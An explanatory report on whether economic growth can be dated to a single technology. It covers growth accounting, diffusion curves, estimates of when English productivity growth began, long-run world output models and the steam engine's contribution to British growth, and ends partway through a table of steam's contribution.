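# Can Economic Growth Be Dated to a Single Technology, or Only to a Bundle of Innovations?

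## What does it mean to date growth to an invention?

Economic growth is the rise over time in the quantity of goods and services that an economy produces. People often link it to a particular invention and year, such as James Watt's steam-engine patent of 1769, the electric generator in the following century, or some future year when a company builds advanced artificial intelligence (AI). These links are hard to check, partly because an invention has more than one date and partly because "growth dates from X" can mean several different things.

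Writers on technology usually follow the economist Joseph Schumpeter in separating invention (the first working version) from innovation (its first use in the economy) and diffusion (its spread among users). Grubler (1997), in *Time for a Change*, illustrates the terms with nuclear power. Enrico Fermi demonstrated controlled fission in a Chicago reactor in 1942. The first commercial plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, opened in 1958, and some forty years later more than a hundred reactors supplied about 20 per cent of American electricity. Across several hundred major innovations of the past two centuries, the gap between invention and first use was typically 15 to 40 years. An invention can therefore predate any measurable effect on output by decades.

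### Output, productivity and the residual

Output per head, which is total output divided by population, is the usual measure of living standards, but it also rises when people work longer hours. Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, removes that effect. It can still rise for two different reasons: workers have more equipment, or people have found a better way to use the same equipment and effort.

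Growth accounting separates the two. Crafts (2010), in *The Contribution of New Technology to Economic Growth*, starts from a production function, Y = A K^a L^(1−a), in which Y is output, K capital, L labour and A total factor productivity. In terms of growth rates this becomes:

growth of output per hour = a × growth of capital per hour + growth of total factor productivity

The number a is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1 per cent. If markets are competitive, it equals the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, so economists can take it from the national accounts. The first term on the right is the contribution of capital deepening, or growth in capital per worker (here, per hour). Suppose a is one third, capital per hour grows by 3 per cent a year and output per hour by 2 per cent. Capital deepening then accounts for 1 percentage point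 of the growth in output per hour. Economists attribute the remaining point to total factor productivity, which they calculate as a remainder because they cannot observe it directly.

Official statisticians do the same calculation every year, with an extra term for changes in the workforce's age, education and sex. American output per hour in private business outside farming rose by 2.2 per cent in 2025. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) attributes 0.9 percentage points of this to capital, 0.4 to changes in the workforce and 0.8 to total factor productivity. These figures don't add up to exactly 2.2 because of rounding.

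The last figure covers more than technology. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists technological change as only one of its sources, alongside economies of scale, better management, gains in efficiency and the movement of resources between uses. The economist Moses Abramovitz called it "some sort of measure of our ignorance" in 1956. It can also miss some of technology's effect, because when a new technique is built into a new machine, part of the gain is counted as capital. The estimate also depends on assumptions. Crafts puts American total factor productivity growth between 1835 and 1890 at 0.24 per cent a year on the standard formula, but at 0.9 per cent if new techniques mainly saved labour and capital was a poor substitute for workers.

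The rest of this report also distinguishes level effects from growth effects. A level effect is a one-off rise in output. The economy ends up, say, 10 per cent richer than it would have been and then grows at its old rate. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the yearly growth rate.

### Three claims in one sentence

"Growth dates from X" may mean that the growth rate changed around the time X appeared. Testing this requires a long, consistent series of output, a statistical test for a structural break (a date at which the average growth rate changes), and an estimate of the margin of error around that date. It also requires choosing which date in X's history to compare with the break. Even a close match is weak evidence that X caused the change, because a war, a change of policy or a new way of collecting the figures can shift the average in the same decade.

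A stronger reading is that X supplied a measurable share of the growth. Economists can estimate that share by giving the technology its own entries in the growth accounts. Crafts (2004), in *Social Savings as a Measure of The Contribution of a New Technology*, sets out the method for information technology. The technology's contribution is the growth of the capital that embodies it, weighted by that capital's share of income, plus productivity growth in the industry that makes it, weighted by that industry's output relative to the whole economy's. Because of these weights, even a spectacular invention adds little to growth at first. An industry whose output equals 1 per cent of the economy's, and whose productivity grows by 10 per cent a year, adds a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth. This is one reason steam's measured contribution was tiny for decades after Watt.

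The other common measure of a share is the social saving, the extra cost of doing the same work with the next-best technology:

social saving = (old unit cost − new unit cost) × quantity used

Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, gives the example of a million people who get something for $8 that used to cost $10, which makes the social saving $2 million. Economists usually state it as a percentage of national income. The formula multiplies the price cut by the quantity people buy at the new price, although many buyers would not have bought at the old one. It therefore exaggerates what users gain, and the exaggeration is greater for bigger inventions. If buyers would spend the same total at any price, the gain to users is 69 per cent of the social saving when the price halves, and 26 per cent when it falls to a tenth. But the formula is an upper bound only on the direct saving. As Crafts points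 out, it leaves out economies of scale among the firms that use the technology, and it undervalues anything that had no close substitute before, such as the speed of a train.

Growth accounting and the social saving make different assumptions about capital. Growth accounting credits a railway with the whole return on the money invested in it, as though that money would otherwise have earned nothing. The social saving leaves out the normal return, because investors could have earned it elsewhere. Leunig therefore expects the growth-accounting figure to be larger, so readers need to know which method produced any percentage attributed to an invention.

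The strongest reading is that the growth would not have happened without the invention. In 1962 the economic historian Fogel described a literature in which the railroad appeared as the "sine qua non" of American growth. The Minneapolis Fed's *Railroad Redux* (2001) recounts the argument that anyone who calls railroads crucial implicitly asserts that the nineteenth-century economy had no effective alternative to them. Testing that claim requires evidence on what the alternatives cost, how far they could have expanded, and how much they would have improved if engineers and investors had had nothing else to work on. The last of these is partly guesswork, and becomes more so with every decade that separates the imagined economy from the real one. A technology's large share in the growth accounts cannot replace this evidence, because a slightly worse rival might have contributed nearly as much.

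Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, doubt that the comparison is usually possible. In five case studies, including railways, electricity and computers, they found that a suitable base case is often missing and that each technology's effect depended on forerunners and complementary developments. They conclude that no single measure, such as growth in gross domestic product (GDP), can capture the impact of technologies that change society itself. Their objection is strongest against claims that an invention was necessary for growth, but narrower estimates, such as the cost of carrying one year's freight by other means, remain reasonably sound.

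### Why even one invention leaves no sharp date

The most favourable case, without these difficulties, is a single invention that is fully understood, works immediately for everyone who adopts it, and has no effect on anyone else. Even this invention does not give growth a date, and a little algebra shows why.

Let G be the rise in the logarithm of output once everybody has adopted the invention, and s(t) the share who have adopted it by year t. The invention's contribution to log output is then G × s(t). Adoption usually follows an S-shaped path, slow at the start, fast in the middle and slow again as the last users come in. The standard formula for such a path is the logistic curve:

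s(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − T)))

T is the year in which half have adopted, and k sets the speed. Growth is the yearly change in log output, so the contribution to growth is the slope of the curve times G:

contribution to growth = G × k × s × (1 − s)

If people adopt after meeting someone who already has, the product s(1 − s) reflects how new adoptions depend on both the share of users to copy and the share of non-users left to copy them. The product is close to zero when almost no one or almost everyone has adopted. It peaks at one quarter when s is one half, so growth gets its largest boost, Gk/4, at that point.

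Suppose, for example, that the invention eventually raises output by 10 per cent, so that G is the logarithm of 1.1, or 0.095, and that adoption takes 30 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent. On a logistic curve that interval equals 4.39/k, so k is about 0.146.

| Years after 1 per cent have adopted | Share who have adopted | Added to yearly growth (percentage points) | Output compared with no invention |
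|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01 | +0.1% |
| 16 | 10% | 0.13 | +1.0% |
| 31 | 50% | 0.35 | +4.9% |
| 46 | 90% | 0.13 | +9.0% |
| 63 | 99% | 0.01 | +9.9% |

A 10 per cent rise in a whole economy's output is a very large gain from one invention. Yet it adds at most about 0.35 percentage points to annual growth, and that peak comes about 31 years after the first 1 per cent have adopted the invention, and later still after the invention itself. Growth in American output per hour fell by more than twice as much between two ordinary years, from 3.0 per cent in 2024 to 2.2 per cent in 2025.

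The table also shows how easily a level effect can be mistaken for a growth effect. The boost grows for three decades, and in year 31 nobody could tell from the figures alone that it is about to shrink. Output ends up 10 per cent higher, whereas it would end up 42 per cent higher if the 0.35-point boost lasted for a century.

Thirty years is close to the median for technology diffusion. Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries*, fitted logistic curves to 1,750 national adoption records covering 112 technologies. The median k was 0.16, which corresponds to 27.5 years from 10 to 90 per cent. Large networks take longer. Grubler estimated that American canals took 31 years, railways 55 and surfaced roads 64. At the railways' pace, the invention in the table would never add more than 0.19 points a year.

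Diffusion has become faster, however, which weakens the argument. Greene and colleagues estimate that the typical time to spread from 10 to 90 per cent was 44 years for a technology that came to market in 1743 and 7.2 years for one from 2011. Over 7.2 years, the same 10 per cent gain in output would add about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth at its peak, enough for people to notice. But small, cheap and standardised products spread fastest in these data, and complex or customised ones more slowly, so it is not obvious that the fastest-spreading products could raise national output by a tenth. Forecasts of a sudden AI-driven jump in growth depend heavily on which pattern AI follows.

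The curve also simplifies in other ways. Users who must reorganise their work first will see the gain some time after they adopt, which makes the hump later and flatter. If the first adopters have the best opportunities, the peak comes sooner.

With several inventions, the humps overlap. One fades as most users come to have the invention, while the next rises, so the total hardly changes. If an invention like the one in the table arrives every twenty years, the combined boost stays between 0.46 and 0.49 percentage points a year once the sequence is well under way. Someone who saw only the output series would find a nearly constant growth rate and couldn't tell when any of the inventions arrived. The example assumes that each invention works independently. Dividing the credit is even harder for bundles, which are sets of innovations whose joint effect is larger than the sum of their separate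 effects.

### Light bulbs, dynamos and microscopes

Not every invention produces a single rise and fall in growth. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) names three types of invention after familiar objects and asks which type generative AI resembles.

The light bulb is an example of a one-off invention. As workplaces gradually adopted it, people saw better and had fewer accidents, and productivity grew faster. Once the market was saturated, the direct boost to growth ended, but productivity stayed at its higher level. This temporary boost is the hump in the table. Baily and colleagues stress that the direct effect of any single invention is limited in this way, however many people use it.

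The dynamo, which turns mechanical energy into electric current, stands for general-purpose technologies, which are used across most of the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions. Replacing a factory's belts and shafts with wires and motors saved energy, which was a light-bulb effect. The wires also let owners lay out their factories differently, which brought further gains. Baily and colleagues describe the result as a series of overlapping light-bulb effects. Continual improvement of the core technology adds to it by raising the level towards which productivity climbs. In the algebra, a dynamo starts further curves and keeps raising its own G.

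The compound microscope is an example of what the published version, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026), calls inventions in the method of invention. These make research cheaper or more effective, so new curves start more often. If the inventions in the example above came every fifteen years instead of every twenty, the average boost would rise from 0.48 to 0.64 points a year for as long as the faster pace lasted. This is a growth effect, but laboratories adopt new instruments gradually, like other users, and the faster pace will not last if discoveries become harder to make.

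The tables of examples in the 2025 paper give exact years for inventions in the method of invention, such as 1608 for the telescope and 1973 for the DNA sequencer. General-purpose technologies, which the paper lists by first impact, mostly get a century or part of one, such as "late 18th century" for the steam engine and "early 20th century" for electricity. Printing appears in both tables. The light bulb does not fit neatly into its class either, because demand for electric light led to the building of central power stations, which could then supply current for many other uses.

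## When did modern growth begin?

Historians have traditionally dated modern growth to Britain's Industrial Revolution, around 1800, when steam engines and mechanised cotton mills were spreading. Economists who have since reconstructed English figures back to the Middle Ages mostly reject that date, but they haven't agreed on another. Some find slow growth from 1270, and others find none until 1600. In one well-known series, English productivity is no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Economists disagree partly because the evidence is thin and partly because some measure wages while others measure output per head or productivity, which did not all start rising at the same time.

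### Productivity from wages and plague

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate total factor productivity in England from 1250 to 1870. Instead of output, they start from the wages of unskilled building workers and the size of the population, which are among the best-measured series over such a long period. Their simplest model has only two inputs, land and labour:

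Y = A Z^α L^(1−α)

Y is output, A productivity, Z land and L labour. Since the amount of land never changes, each extra worker adds less to output than the one before. If employers compete for workers, the wage equals what the last worker adds. In logarithms, this gives

w = constant + a − αl

where w is the real wage, a productivity and l the number of workers. This is a labour demand curve. On a chart of wages against population it slopes downwards, and α is its steepness. A plague or a baby boom moves the economy along the curve, whereas a rise in productivity shifts the whole curve up.

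Bouscasse and colleagues estimate α from the effects of the Black Death, which reached England in 1348 and, by their reckoning, cut the population by 32 per cent. The state of the economy did not cause the plague, so the rise in wages that followed shows how employers respond when labour becomes scarce. The researchers compare the 1340s with the 1360s and skip the 1350s, because a law of 1351 was meant to hold wages at their old level. They find an α of 0.70, so a 1 per cent fall in the number of workers raises wages by about 0.7 per cent. They can then calculate changes in productivity from wages and population. If the population grows by 10 per cent and wages stay the same, productivity must have risen by about 7 per cent, because otherwise wages would have fallen by that much.

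The main finding is almost visible in the population and wage data, without the algebra. Between 1300 and 1450, repeated plagues halved the population, and real wages rose. Then the population recovered and wages fell, until by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had grown in the meantime, the same number of workers would have earned more. Later in the seventeenth century, population and wages began to rise together, which cannot happen unless demand for labor increases.

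To date the change, the paper models productivity as a random walk with drift, meaning that each decade it changes by an average growth rate plus a random amount. The average growth rate can change twice. One change is fixed in advance at 1810, to represent the Industrial Revolution, and the date of the other is estimated from the data, among the decades between 1550 and 1800. The most probable decade for this earlier break is the 1600s, which the paper shortens to "1600". But the probability that the break came before 1640 is only 60 per cent, and the probability that it came before 1680 is 73 per cent, which leaves a better than one-in-four chance of a later date.

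In their preferred version, productivity growth was zero before 1600, 2 per cent a decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5 per cent a decade from 1810 to 1860. These rates are very low by modern standards. At 2 per cent a decade, productivity takes about 350 years to double. The estimate of zero is also uncertain. The world population estimates that the economist Michael Kremer used in 1993 imply productivity growth of about 0.4 per cent a decade between 1200 and 1500, which the English data cannot rule out.

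### How far the dates move

Bouscasse and colleagues' estimates changed considerably over several drafts. In the 2021 draft, they reported a dramatic acceleration with the Industrial Revolution, according to the abstract quoted in the Marginal Revolution post *When Did Growth Begin?* In the March 2023 draft, they dated this second turning point half a century earlier and found a much smaller acceleration.

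| Version | Second turning point | Growth per decade from 1600 until then | Growth per decade afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 draft | 1810 | 4% | 18% |
| 2023 draft | 1760 | 3% | 6% |
| 2025 paper, preferred version | 1810 | 2% | 5% |
| 2025 paper, land's importance held constant | 1810 | 3% | 16% |
| 2025 paper, same but without capital | 1810 | 4% | 19% |

Most of the variation in the last column comes from the treatment of land. Before coal, people got their energy from firewood, draught animals and their own muscles, all of which needed land for wood, fodder or food. Coal already supplied half the energy used in England and Wales in 1700, when hardly anyone had a steam engine, and 92 per cent in 1850. Land therefore limited production less and less. Rents rose only modestly after 1760, while the amounts of labour and capital grew much more. Using this evidence in their model, Bouscasse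 and colleagues infer that a 1 per cent increase in land raised output by 0.54 per cent before the Industrial Revolution, but by only 0.29 per cent by 1860.

If they ignore land's declining importance, they have to explain why wages rose while England's population more than tripled, from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. With land as important as before, so many extra workers should have pushed wages down sharply, and only very fast productivity growth, the 16 per cent, could have made up for it. If land mattered less, the extra workers lowered wages less, and 5 per cent is enough. They call the choice between counting the change as productivity growth and counting it as structural change "a matter of how detailed a model one considers". The effect of coal and steam therefore appears as a large break in productivity if the change is counted as productivity growth, and as a modest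 one if it is counted as structural change.

The 2023 and 2025 rates differ because the two versions treat working days differently. The 2023 draft used estimates in which the number of days people worked each year rose well above its medieval level after 1600. More working days mean more labour, so productivity must have grown faster to keep wages up. The preferred 2025 version assumes that working days stayed constant, because historians dispute how much they changed. With the changing days restored, the rates return to 3 and 6 per cent.

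The year 1600 is the most likely first break in every variant of the model, whichever wage or population series the authors use. The break at the Industrial Revolution has weaker support because they imposed its date. In 2023 they also ran the model with only one break in the six centuries and estimated its date from the data. This gave a 54 per cent probability that the break fell between 1570 and 1670 and a 39 per cent probability that it fell between 1760 and 1860, which favours the earlier period but does not settle the date.

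The method also assumes that wages followed what workers produced. If employers always underpaid by the same proportion, the estimates would not be affected. But if workers gradually became freer to bargain or move, wages would catch up with output, and the model would count the change as productivity growth. Bouscasse and colleagues expect this bias to be small because the process was slow. However, growth of 2 per cent a decade is also slow, so the bias could still matter for the years just after 1600.

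### The other English series

The economic historian Gregory Clark built the most comprehensive earlier productivity series, which starts in 1209. Clark took a weighted average of wages, rents and returns on capital, reasoning that an economy can pay more for all its inputs only if it gets more out of them. In this series, productivity is no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. However, the 2010 version contained an error that lowered productivity by about a fifth between 1540 and 1550, which Clark corrected in 2016, and the data on land rents are noisy before the eighteenth century. Clark also remarked that the swings in the series, unless they were measurement error, implied "quite inexplicable fluctuations" in the pre-industrial economy. The lack of long-run growth is also hard to reconcile with Robert Allen's estimate that total factor productivity in farming was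 162 per cent higher in 1850 than in 1500.

Stephen Broadberry and co-authors estimated output per head from 1270 and found slow but steady growth from the start. Some of the conflict with the 1600 date arises because the two measures differ. After the Black Death each survivor had more land to work, so output per head could rise without any new technique. But this cannot fully explain the growth, because the population had recovered by the early 1600s and the gain should then have disappeared. Yet a 2018 study by Patrick Wallis and colleagues, drawing on Broadberry's data, estimated that labour productivity in agriculture, industry and services all began to rise around 1600, just as the share of workers in farming began its long decline.

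Crafts and Knick Harley had already weakened the case for the traditional date in the 1980s. They worked forwards from the eighteenth century and concluded that British output grew more slowly during the Industrial Revolution than earlier estimates had suggested. Nobody disputed roughly how rich Britain was at the end of it, so slower growth meant that Britain must have been richer at the beginning and that some of the growth had come earlier.

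Dating modern growth by real wages alone would put its start later than any of these authors do. English real wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800. They began to rise strongly around 1810 in Clark's series, and a few decades later in two others. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the delay to population growth, which held wages down while productivity was already rising.

### What happened around 1600?

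If growth in England did begin around 1600, it began about 170 years before Watt's patent and well before the Glorious Revolution of 1688. Douglass North and Barry Weingast credited the Revolution, which gave Parliament more power, with making property secure. In the simplest version of the model, however, productivity had already risen by a third by 1680, and its growth did not jump after 1688. It grew by 4.2 per cent a decade from 1640 to 1680 and 4.5 per cent a decade from 1680 to 1810.

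The best candidate among inventions is printing with movable type, which spread across Europe after 1450. Books became much cheaper, literacy in England rose greatly in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and cities with early presses grew faster than similar cities without them. But if printing caused an upturn in growth in 1600, the 150-year delay needs explaining. Most of the other candidates that Bouscasse and colleagues discuss are political, social and economic changes rather than inventions. Henry VIII confiscated the monasteries' land, creating a large market in it. Skilled Protestants fled to England from persecution on the continent. Small farmers had gained firmer rights to their land, which gave them a reason to improve it. Foreign trade grew quickly, the East India Company received its charter in 1600, and London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670.

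These changes probably reinforced one another, and dates alone cannot show how much each contributed. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, for example, argue that Atlantic trade enriched merchants, who then demanded secure property rights and won them in the Civil War and the Glorious Revolution. On this account, growth came before the institutions often credited with causing it.

Robert Allen argues that spinning machines and steam engines were worth inventing in eighteenth-century Britain because high wages and cheap coal made it profitable to replace workers with fuel and equipment. The high wages came partly from growth in the previous century. If Allen is right, the inventions that people usually credit with starting growth were partly a product of it, though they may well have kept it going.

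### Ten thousand years of world output

A turning point is hard to distinguish from a slow acceleration in a few centuries of data from one country. Several authors have therefore looked at the whole world over thousands of years. They study total output, which grows with population as well as with output per person. Before 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, so estimates of early output are mostly estimates of population.

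In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson describes history as a few long periods in which output doubled at regular intervals. He adds together several exponential curves, or modes, with different doubling times. The fastest-growing mode is negligible at first but eventually outgrows the others, and the growth rate of the total then rises to match its own. Four modes fit the 54 data points, which run from 2 million BC to the present, with an average error of 1.8 per cent. Hanson also tried a formula in which an old and a new mode can help or displace each other, which fits about equally well with only three modes.

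| Mode | Doubling time, four separate modes | Became the largest in | Doubling time, three interacting modes | Became the largest in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC (start of data) | 224,000 years | 2 million BC (start of data) |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| No obvious name | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

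The two versions give nearly the same date for farming. For industry, the three-mode version gives 2020 and the other gives 1903, or 1730 if its unnamed mode counts as the first phase of industry. Hanson prefers the three-mode version. In it, farming competed with hunting for the same land and labour and replaced it fairly sharply, while industry and farming supported each other. Better farming freed workers for factories, for instance, and factories supplied better tools. Such modes blend gradually, so there is no obvious year when industry took over. When Hanson refitted this version using only data up to 1900, industry's doubling time barely changed, but its date shifted from 2020 to about 2060. He concluded that the estimates of timing seem less reliable than those of growth rates.

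A growth mode has no exact beginning, even when the table gives it an exact date. In the four-mode version, the mode that doubles every 58 years overtakes farming in 1730. The doubling times imply that it made up 1 per cent of world output by about 1320 and 10 per cent by the 1530s.

If history has had only three or four modes, nearly all famous inventions did not start a new one. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, a 2022 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that ordinary innovation consists of many small, largely independent improvements, which add up to a smooth total. Growth jumped, in his account, only when people found a much better way to spread improvements. Early humans learned to copy one another's behaviour. Farming made populations denser and more settled, which may have linked them into one network of trade and travel. For industry, he tentatively suggests science,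 through which distant experts shared techniques using mathematics and Latin. One piece of evidence is that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, the same pace as world output in the four-mode version, although in 1750 output was taking around a century to double.

Hanson's view gives some support to both answers. He thinks that one final step probably triggered each jump, because the jumps were short compared with the periods before them, but that this step may have required several others first. In his account, writing and electronic computers were perhaps necessary for later growth but did not change the growth rate when they appeared. His account is weakest where it separates creating improvements from spreading them. A reader commented under the post that natural selection and human imitation do both at once, since copying with small errors also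 produces new variants. Almost any common cause is also hard to test, because there have been only a handful of jumps, the oldest of them biological.

### One accelerating curve

Kremer's 1993 account needs no separate modes. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and in a poor economy higher output supports more people. The growth rate therefore rises with the size of the economy:

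growth rate of Y = s × Y^B

Here s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is exponential, with a fixed doubling time. If B is 1, as in Kremer's version, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first doubling took 1,000 years, the next would take 500 and the one after that 250, and output would become infinite after 2,000 years. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended such a curve for population and, apparently as a joke, predicted that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth has slowed since its peak in 1968.

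On a curve like this, growth is slow for a very long time and then fast, with no distinct event in between to mark its beginning. *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (Nielsen, 2015) takes this idea furthest and finds no unusual acceleration in world output between AD 1000 and 1955. Its test relies on the fact that the reciprocal of output falls in a straight line when B is 1. This test is poor at detecting changes after 1800, because output was already large by then and its reciprocal was close to zero.

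David Roodman built a more demanding test for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2020. His model adds random shocks to the curve and lets their effects carry forward, so that a plague or a lucky discovery can alter growth over the next thousand years. Fitted to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, the model tracks the broad path well. Of twenty simulated histories, one took off before 3000 BC and others still had not by AD 5000, which suggests that chance strongly influenced when growth became fast.

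Roodman then asked whether the Industrial Revolution was just another random fluctuation around the curve. He fitted the model only to data up to 1700 and simulated many paths forward to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of those paths. He repeated the exercise for 1870 and 1913, each time including all the earlier data, and output was again above the 90th percentile. If the model were right, three such results in a row would be very unlikely. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. He also found that growth after 1990 was slower than the curve implies. This is fairly strong evidence against a single smooth curve, especially since Roodman had built one himself.

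Both approaches depend on early figures that may be close to worthless. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what appears to be a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He also examined archaeological data that economists had not used before, and mostly did not find the steady acceleration that Kremer's theory requires. He thinks a one-off transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well, but adds that we know very little about growth before modern times.

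In a reply, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted much of the criticism of the data but not the conclusion. He agreed that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population of AD 1 would be enough to remove the apparent acceleration between ancient and medieval times. But discarding the bad data also discards some of the evidence against a single curve. Christiano thinks a series of three exponentials fits the comparatively good data since 1500 badly, even though its additional adjustable parameters should make it fit better. He also suggested how a jump could appear without any sudden event. If a small region grows much faster than everywhere else, it barely affects world growth until it makes up a sizeable share of the total, and then world growth climbs quickly. On that view, the jump in world output around 1820 would partly reflect how large the fast-growing countries had become by then.

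Nobody seriously disputes that growth has been far faster in the last two centuries or so than in any earlier period, as Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* observes. The data for earlier millennia are too poor to establish whether this was a new mode of growth or the continuation of a long acceleration.

### A hundred and fifty years at 2 per cent

American data since about 1870 are far better, but they pose the opposite puzzle, because major new technologies barely show up in them. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) reports that growth in the United States has been stable at roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years, a rate that doubles income per person every 35 years and has raised it almost twentyfold. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) reproduces the chart, on which the Great Depression and the recovery during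 the Second World War are large departures from the line, but the technologies Jones lists beside it do not stand out. Edison began experimenting with electric light in the 1870s, and fifty years later electricity had transformed factories and cities. Cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, semiconductors, personal computers and the internet followed. In *The Great Inflection?* (Clancy and Besiroglu, 2023), a debate, the economist Matt Clancy remarks that anyone who looked for electricity, modern chemistry or computers on a growth chart would see almost nothing.

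If growth is the sum of thousands of improvements, as Hanson thinks, then no single technology may matter much. Even electricity would be a modest part of the total, and without it, other improvements would have made up most of the lost growth.

On the other reading, each technology plays a large role by replacing earlier ones as a source of growth. Steam and railways had less left to add as they matured, and electricity and the car arrived in time to take over, as computers did later. Clancy describes a simple model of this process. Suppose every task involved in inventing things needs 1 per cent more hours each year because the easier discoveries have already been made. Growth would slow if nothing else changed. But suppose machines also take over 1 per cent of the tasks each year, and the people who did them move to the remaining tasks. The two effects cancel, and growth stays at 2 per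 cent. Growth in this model depends on new technology, even though new technology never raises the growth rate.

The chart cannot distinguish between these readings, partly because it is too noisy. The invention in the earlier example, which eventually raised output by 10 per cent, added at most 0.35 percentage points to yearly growth. If growth typically departs from its average by 4 points in a given year, an average over thirty years still has a standard error of about 0.7 points, twice the size of that boost. A technology could therefore have supplied a sixth of American growth for a generation without being visible in the chart.

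A long gap between major technologies would help show whether growth depends on any single one. Growth should slow during the gap if each technology has to replace the last, and continue much as before if no single one matters. But some major technology has been spreading through the American economy in nearly every decade since 1870, so there has been no gap long enough to test this.

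## How much did the steam engine add?

People who date modern growth to a single invention most often choose Watt's steam engine. Economic historians have tested this choice for Britain, where steam power first became important. They have estimated how many engines were at work, what each unit of power cost and how much steam added to growth.

### A series of engines

The steam engine was a series of machines built over some 150 years. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston into the partial vacuum. The water also chilled the cylinder, so the next charge of steam lost much of its heat rewarming it. James Watt's patent of 1769 introduced a separate condenser, which let the cylinder stay hot. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004) reports that coal use fell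 from about 30 pounds per horsepower per hour in Newcomen's engines to 12.5 in Watt's.

Watt's engines still worked at low pressure. High-pressure steam can do more work per pound of coal, because it keeps expanding and pushing the piston after the engine cuts off the supply. Arthur Woolf pioneered such engines in early nineteenth-century Cornwall, where the tin mines needed constant pumping and coal had to come by sea from Wales. From 1811 a monthly report compared the performance of the county's engines, so engineers could copy whatever worked. By the early 1830s their improvements were saving coal worth £84,300 a year.

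The cotton mills of Lancashire did not adopt Cornwall's high-pressure engines for decades. They had cheap coal and needed reliable power, and the new engines would have cost more to install. Many engineers outside Cornwall also doubted the Cornish figures, and one argued in 1838 that they exceeded the limits set by nature. High-pressure steam became economical in textile mills only after the invention of the Lancashire boiler in the early 1840s, and the theory of heat did not explain its advantage until about 1850. Coal use fell to 5 pounds per horsepower per hour in the mid-nineteenth century and to 2 pounds in the early twentieth. The Corliss engine, an American design first installed in Britain in 1861, had better valves that saved fuel and made the power steadier. Watt had cut coal use by a factor of 2.4, and later engineers cut it by a further factor of six.

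Steam shipping depended on the same improvements. A steamer first crossed the Atlantic under continuous steam in 1838, but early steamships burned 10 pounds of coal per horsepower per hour and carried so much of it that they had little room for cargo. In 1870 steam was still uneconomic on voyages longer than about 3,500 miles. By the 1890s steamers could profitably sail from Britain to the Far East and California, partly because cheap steel had made their hulls lighter.

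### A slow spread

John Kanefsky's estimates of the power installed in Britain, which Crafts uses, show how long steam took to replace other sources of power. The costs in the last column are for a typical Lancashire textile mill, except the 1760 figure, which is for a Newcomen engine at a mine.

| Year | Steam (horsepower) | Water (horsepower) | Wind (horsepower) | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
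|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | 10,000 | £33.5 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | 15,000 | £20.4 |
| 1830 | 165,000 | 165,000 | 20,000 | £20.4 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | 10,000 | £8.0 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | 5,000 | £4.0 (1910) |

Steam did not supply as much power as water in Britain until 1830, 61 years after Watt's patent. Water power had itself more than doubled since 1760. Steam engines made up about 1.5 per cent of Britain's capital in 1830. Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills had almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services had hardly any. Manufacturers were slower still to adopt steam in America, where in most places it did not become cheaper than water for them until the 1850s.

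Britain would have lost little by 1800 if Watt had never improved Newcomen's engine, because so few engines were at work. The economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann put the loss at about 0.1 per cent of national income in that year (cited in Crafts 2002, *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*). The economy was growing by about 1.2 per cent a year, so without Watt's engine Britain would have reached the same income roughly a month later. The estimate does not cover what Britain would have lost without any steam engines, or what it would have lost by 1870.

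### Steam in the growth accounts

Crafts used the growth-accounting method for a single technology to measure the whole series of steam engines from 1760 to 1910. For stationary engines, such as those in mills and mines, he measured the growth of capital by horsepower and steam's own productivity gain by the social saving from cheaper power.

Between 1870 and 1910, for example, income from steam engines was about 2.2 per cent of national income, and horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year. Multiplying the two gives a contribution from capital deepening of 0.09 percentage points a year. The yearly cost of one horsepower also fell, from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. Saving £3.9 on each of 9.659 million horsepower comes to £37.67 million, or 1.84 per cent of GDP. Spread over 40 years, this adds 0.05 percentage points a year, for a total of 0.14.

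Crafts made similar estimates for steamships and for railways, which at first depended entirely on steam. The table gives the results in percentage points a year.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | All steam | All steam, without capital deepening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none | none | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | none | negligible | 0.02 | 0.001 |
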